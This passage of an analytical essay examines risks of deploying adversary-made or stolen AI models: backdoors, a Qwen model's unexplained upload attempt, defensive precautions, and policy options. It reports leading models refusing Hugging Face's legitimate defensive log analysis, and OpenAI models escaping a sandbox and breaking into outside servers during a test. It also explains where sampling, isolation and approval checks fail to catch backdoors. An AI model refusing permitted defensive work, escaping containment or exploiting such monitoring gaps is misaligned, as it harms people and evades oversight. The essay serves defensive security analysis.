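In CrowdStrike's tests, by contrast, a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers often showed stronger biases than R1. The training data may explain the difference. Training a copy on answers about option prices would transfer little of the teacher model's bias about the Uyghurs, whereas DeepSeek may have used answers on a wider range of subjects.

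Censorship is also easy to target with retraining because developers know which topics to test. A developer can ask about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, correct the answer and ask again. Success with such questions is little evidence that retraining would remove a backdoor whose trigger the developer does not know. In the experiments with backdoored Llama models that learned to talk like pirates, the hidden response disappeared and then came back after more training.

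### The public record on backdoors

In August 2026 the technology magazine Rest of World reported that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, although American officials cited backdoors as a reason for restrictions (summarized in Drecksler, 2026, *No security backdoor has been publicly documented*). Albergotti had reached a similar conclusion a few days earlier.

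Two months later, an incident with another Alibaba model seemed to challenge this. The Canadian AI company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which had been downloaded more than three million times since its release in August (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the computer had and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. It had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

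*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that such attempts occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls to the model. A service that made ten million calls a week could see up to 100 of them. Cohere also gave the model the beginning of its own command and had it write the rest hundreds of times. In 23 to 36 percent of these continuations, the model tried to contact an address where cloud servers get their temporary access keys. Cohere could not tell whether the attempted upload was deliberate or left over from training. Cohere competes with Alibaba, which had not responded to reporters by the following day.

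Researchers at the Israeli security company Check Point replayed the moment of the upload 64 times to see whether it had a fixed destination, which a spy would normally need to receive the data (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that they got 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. Changing the order in which the prompt listed two transfer programs also changed how often the model tried to use the network. These results look more like the model reproducing scraps of code from its training data than a planned upload. Code written in China would often contain Alibaba Cloud addresses. Researchers cited in Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) also considered a training quirk more likely than espionage.

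Wes points out that the replays began after the model had started its upload command. They show that it had not settled on a destination at that point, but not why it decided to upload anything. A clean rerun of the whole task produced an ordinary detection rule, as would be expected if the upload was a rare accident or came from a backdoor whose trigger was missing from the rerun. It would help to know whether the original storage address existed and who controlled it.

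Rest of World's statement therefore still appears to hold in early December 2026. Hirundo describes the earlier CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as "early evidence of backdoors", but neither company claimed to have found one. If political words trigger insecure code by accident, the weakness is closer to a natural trojan. The public record may also be incomplete. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese models, with a classified annex, warning that the models' behavior can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

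### Telling sabotage from accident

Weakness explains why 59 percent of Qwen's programs were hackable even for a Chinese contractor, but not why the figure was higher for an American one, since a weak model should write bad code for everyone. However, a weak model might be confused by unusual requests, such as those involving Tibetan industrial control systems. Researchers could test this by naming customers that are just as unusual but politically harmless, such as a power plant in Bhutan. Weakness will also become a less convincing explanation as Chinese models improve. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at developing working attacks on software than any earlier open-weight model, so it should be able to recognize vulnerable code.

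If political training causes the flaws, they should appear with the same subjects as the censorship and shrink when the censorship is removed. DeepSeek-R1 fits the first prediction and Hirundo's Qwen fits the second. American models might show the same effect with customers their makers have taught them to distrust. The Islamic State was one of the customers named in CrowdStrike's tests, so a full table of how each Western model treated it would help check this. If those models also wrote worse code for the Islamic State, R1's behavior would look like an ordinary result of teaching a model to disapprove of someone.

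A model can also absorb political bias without its maker training it to. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that governments' control of the media already affects models through their training data. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, though nobody thinks their American makers wanted this.

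A saboteur would probably choose a less obvious trigger than "Tibet", which is among the first words a suspicious tester would try. The saboteur would also want the program to work, so that the customer installs it, and to contain a flaw that the saboteur knows how to find. Invalid PHP would not run, and anyone could exploit an administrator's page that has no login. In the laboratory experiments with planted backdoors, models often responded to the trigger nearly every time before retraining, whereas R1's rate of vulnerable code rose by 8.2 percentage points. But a maker might prefer a small increase because it would be easier to pass off as a mistake, like the flaws in Crypto AG's machines.

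Comparing average rates of vulnerable code can't show whether a model was deliberately tampered with. Finding the same unusual flaw in many programs, always with the same trigger and never without it, would be stronger evidence, especially if hackers linked to the Chinese state were already using that flaw. Even then, the maker might not be responsible, because outsiders can also poison training data, as Staheli (2026) warned a US commission on China. Training records or a witness from inside the company would be better evidence. The Swiss learned who owned Crypto AG from intelligence, after their laboratory had failed to prove any tampering.

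Even an accidental weakness can become useful to the maker's government. Remler notes that under Chinese rules from 2021, companies must report security vulnerabilities to the authorities before disclosing them publicly. It is unclear whether the rules cover a model's tendency to write bad code for certain customers. But if DeepSeek told the government that its model omits login checks when it writes websites for Uyghur groups, Chinese intelligence could look for those websites.

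## Precautions for running a model made by an adversary

A captor that cannot prove its model is clean can still limit the damage from a bad answer. Governments have published plenty of advice on this for legitimate customers. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the NSA and other security agencies from the United States and four other countries tell organizations that run another developer's model to get a threat model, a description of the likely attacks, from the developer. A captor can't expect its adversary to provide one. Most of the other advice still applies, but how much protection the captor needs depends on how it uses the model.

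### Studying the model, taking its advice and letting it act

In the earlier example, an intelligence service's stolen model leaves ship movements out of its summary whenever a report contains a code word. If the service only studies the model, its engineers run old reports through it on a separate computer to see how well it works and what its maker can do. An omission may mislead them about the model, but no commander acts on the summary. Malicious code in the model's files could still attack the engineers' computer.

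If analysts use the summaries as advice, an omission can affect a decision unless somebody reads the original report. Analysts will probably read the originals less often as they come to trust the model, which would increase the damage from omissions.

If the service lets the model act, it might connect the model's summaries to a program that sends patrol aircraft wherever ships have appeared. If a summary then omits a ship, no patrol is sent, and no analyst has a chance to notice the omission. A model that can open files and contact other computers can also do new kinds of harm, such as deleting records or sending them elsewhere. As the loss L from a bad answer grows, the tolerable failure rate G/(G + L) falls, so a model can be good enough for the laboratory but far too risky for directing patrols.

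In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries recommend using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The advice covers agents from any maker, including friendly ones. Few military tasks would qualify. The agencies also observe that agents increasingly support critical work in defense, so some users evidently accept more risk than the advice allows.

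### Isolation from networks

The NSA and its partners advise organizations to inspect an imported model in a separate secure area before running it on their ordinary network. Staff should also run it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, and have a firewall block every connection not on an approved list. Isolation is the best protection against a model that reveals its own capture or sends documents to its maker. When Alibaba's Qwen tried to upload a file during Cohere's tests, it failed because it had no outside connection.

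Isolating the model does not stop it from omitting the ships, because the service itself brings the code word onto the closed network in a report. Officers then read an ordinary summary that leaves the ships out.

Sandboxes can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from one during a test of their hacking skills. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for other computers. To look for answers to the test, they then broke into accounts on several online services and into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack ended on July 13, but OpenAI's staff reportedly didn't see the first signs of the escape until the following weekend. Nothing indicates that anyone had planted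 this behavior.

A captor can prevent this kind of escape by running the model on a computer with no network connection and carrying reports in on disks. This is practical for a model that summarizes reports, but not for one that must act on other networks.

### File formats and serving software

Some model files contain program code as well as weights, and the code can run as soon as somebody loads the model. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, a guide by agencies from eight countries, recommends formats that hold only weights. These formats rarely have significant drawbacks and keep out such code, but they do not remove a backdoor in the weights.

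Many models also need extra code from their developer to run. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the 60 leading text models on Hugging Face needed such code. They showed that it could make a model memorize passwords and other secrets while its new owner fine-tuned it offline. Anyone who could later query the finished model could extract the secrets, and in the main tests more than 98 percent were recovered exactly. Isolation during training did not prevent the theft, because the secrets leaked later, through the model's answers.

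The intelligence service would be fairly safe from this if no one but its own officers could question the summarizer, but not if it shared the model with an ally or used it in a public service. It could avoid the problem by writing its own code to run the model, as a thief who took only the weights may have to do anyway. A captor that seizes a whole device will be more tempted to keep the software that came with it.

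Users can also compare a file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since then. This helps against a criminal who tampers with a download, but not against a malicious developer. Even familiar software can be unsafe. The eight-country guide describes a 2024 case in which people who installed a compromised AI library also unknowingly installed a cryptocurrency-mining program.

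### Comparison with unrelated models

Suppose the service handles 1,000 reports a day and has both the stolen model and a model of its own summarize each one. If one summary mentions ships and the other doesn't, an officer reads the report. This can catch the omission even though nobody knows the code word. It can also catch many ordinary mistakes, as well as falsehoods that the maker planted.

The extra work depends on how often the models disagree for innocent reasons. If they disagree on 5 percent of reports, officers have to read about 50 a day. If the service's own model is so poor that the two disagree on 40 percent, officers have to read 400, and the stolen model saves much less work. The eight-country guide recommends comparing models but warns that the expense may not be worthwhile for low-risk uses.

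Comparing the captured model's answers with those of the state's own model cannot catch an error that both models share. A state also usually steals a model because it has nothing as good, so its own model may be too weak to check answers to the hardest questions, which are the ones it most wants help with.

### Retraining

The eight-country guide also lists fine-tuning, compression and removing some of the weights as ways to reduce the danger from poisoning and hidden malware, though they often reduce performance too. In the experiments with planted backdoors, however, retraining often left the backdoor in place, and fine-tuning or compression could even activate hidden behavior. Retraining works best on faults that the captor can see, such as censorship or a weakness with long reports.

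Reese and colleagues recommend combining protections, including checks on where the model came from, filters on its inputs and outputs, and continuous monitoring. The NSA and its partners advise fully evaluating every new version and keeping protected copies of earlier ones, so that users can go back to them if something goes wrong.

### Human review and monitoring

The model would save little time if officers reread every report. Suppose they check a random 5 percent of the summaries against the originals. If the maker uses the code word in ten reports, the chance that they check at least one of them is

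1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent.

Checking 20 percent of the summaries would raise this to 89 percent. But if the maker uses the word only once, just before an important operation, the chances at the two rates of checking are only 5 and 20 percent. The service would do better to check every summary that bears on a major decision and sample the rest.

Officers can catch false facts in a model's summary more easily than omissions. If the service requires the summary to cite a passage in the original report for every statement, an officer can check the cited passage and find, for example, that the model named the wrong commander of a brigade. To find an omission, the officer has to read the whole report.

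The NSA and its partners also advise users to log a model's inputs, outputs and internal states. If the service later discovered the code word, it could search the log for every report that contained it and correct the summaries. Detecting the backdoor while it is active is harder. Reese and colleagues describe small classifiers that recognize an active backdoor from a language model's internal calculations. The classifiers' median score was an almost perfect 0.993, but the researchers had trained them on examples containing the trigger, which a captor does not have.

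### Limits on tools

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs updates on a company's computers. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it does both and destroys records that investigators might need. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires. They also warn against checking its permissions only at startup.

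Under such rules, the summarizer could open the day's reports and write to one folder, but could not send email, browse the web or delete anything. This would block many of the ways a backdoor or a hidden instruction in a report could do harm, and an attempt to use a forbidden tool would alert the service that something was wrong. The rules would not stop the model from leaving a ship out of its summary, because it needs no tools to do that.

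Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies also want people to approve any high-impact action. An officer could confirm each strike or change of patrol. This protects against harmful actions that the model proposes, but not against its failure to propose a necessary patrol, which the officer would never see. Approval also takes time. Someone with ten seconds to confirm a target can do little more than trust the model, and a drone can't request approval while the enemy is jamming its radio.

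### The maker's identical copy

A captured model can be dangerous even if its maker never planted anything in it. The maker still has the same weights and can search them for accidental weaknesses, even if it starts only after discovering the theft. Attackers normally have to probe an enemy's system from outside, where the enemy may notice, but the maker can test inputs on its own computers and then use only the ones that work.

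Suppose one phrase in a million happens to make the summarizer leave ships out of its summaries. A captor that tests 1,000 phrases has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding one, while the maker can test ten million and expect to find about ten. The maker can then put one in documents it expects the captor to collect. If the model is open-weight, other countries can search for such phrases too.

Even if the captor fine-tunes its copy, prompts that the adversary develops on the original model may still work on it. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. On fine-tuned versions of a small Llama 2 model, these prompts worked 47.4 percent of the time when the researchers developed them on the fine-tuned version, and 24.4 percent when they used the same method with access only to the original. A method designed to find prompts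 that transfer from the original to its fine-tuned versions succeeded 69.6 percent of the time. Compressing the fine-tuned models made little difference. Further training on human preferences lowered the success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points across eight models.

These were older models with 7 to 13 billion weights, and prompts that overcome refusals may carry over more or less easily than phrases that make a summarizer omit something. The results still suggest that a captor should not rely on fine-tuning to make the maker's copy useless.

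The captor has a better chance of protecting itself if it relies on parts of the system that the maker can't examine. It can keep its instructions secret and compare the summaries with those of an unrelated model. It could also have another model reword each report before the summarizer reads it. That might break up a carefully chosen phrase, but it might also lose important details.

### Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model

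Hugging Face's response to the OpenAI models' attack shows how useful a rival country's model can be. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and wanted to use AI to help reconstruct what had happened. It first tried leading models available only through their makers' servers (Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini). They refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker.

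Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the log, which referred to stolen passwords and keys, within the company.

The company was using the model for advice that people could check, because its staff had the original log and outside specialists were also investigating. Z.ai could hardly have prepared a backdoor for an attack that nobody had planned. A more realistic danger was that the attacker's text contained instructions for any model that read it, which is a good reason to give a model few tools for such work. An ordinary mistake could also have led the team to overlook a stolen password.

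Hugging Face advises others to prepare for an emergency by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves. The company's business depends partly on open-weight models, so it has an interest in recommending them. The advice is still sensible, because an attack leaves little time for careful testing.

### Bans, standards and the cost of refusal

Some governments have restricted AI by country of origin. In February 2025 Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their devices. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress that June, proposed to bar federal agencies from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing.

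Supporters of a ban argue that Chinese models could contain backdoors and take business from American companies. A ban based on a model's origin also has the practical advantage that it doesn't depend on testing for backdoors, since no test can certify that a large model has none. The case for a ban is strongest for apps and hosted services, which send users' data to the developer, and weaker for a model that a government runs on its own isolated computers.

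Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that backdoors are possible but opposes sorting models into good and bad by country. He notes that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. This argument applies only to a national ban, because a ban limited to government agencies would not have covered a private company. Hugging Face might also have managed with an open-weight model from a third country. American developers could reduce the problem by relaxing their safeguards for security teams whose identity they have verified.

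The main alternative to a ban is a security standard that applies to every model, wherever it comes from. Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team of testers or a certification body examine models before anyone uses them in critical systems. Sherman wants tests based on the experience of professional network defenders. Such tests could reveal measurable weaknesses, such as how readily agents built on DeepSeek's models follow malicious instructions. Some American models might fail them too. But a model with a backdoor can still pass, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

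A government could also base its rules on how it uses a model. It could let its laboratories study any adversary's model on isolated machines and let analysts use the model's advice where they can check it against documents. It could reserve the ban for systems that act on networks or weapons, where the other precautions are weakest. The American bill partly takes this approach by making exceptions for research and testing.

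Refusing these models has become harder as more people use them. War on the Rocks' *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) puts Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads at 1 percent in late 2024 and 30 percent at the end of 2025. It also describes the AI software supply chain as extremely hard to audit. An agency that bans Kimi by name might still buy a programming tool built on it, such as Cursor's Composer 2, unless the agency requires suppliers to disclose which models their products are built on.

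The further a state's own models lag behind a stolen one, the more the state loses by keeping the stolen model in a laboratory instead of using it. The state also has fewer good models for checking the stolen model's answers.
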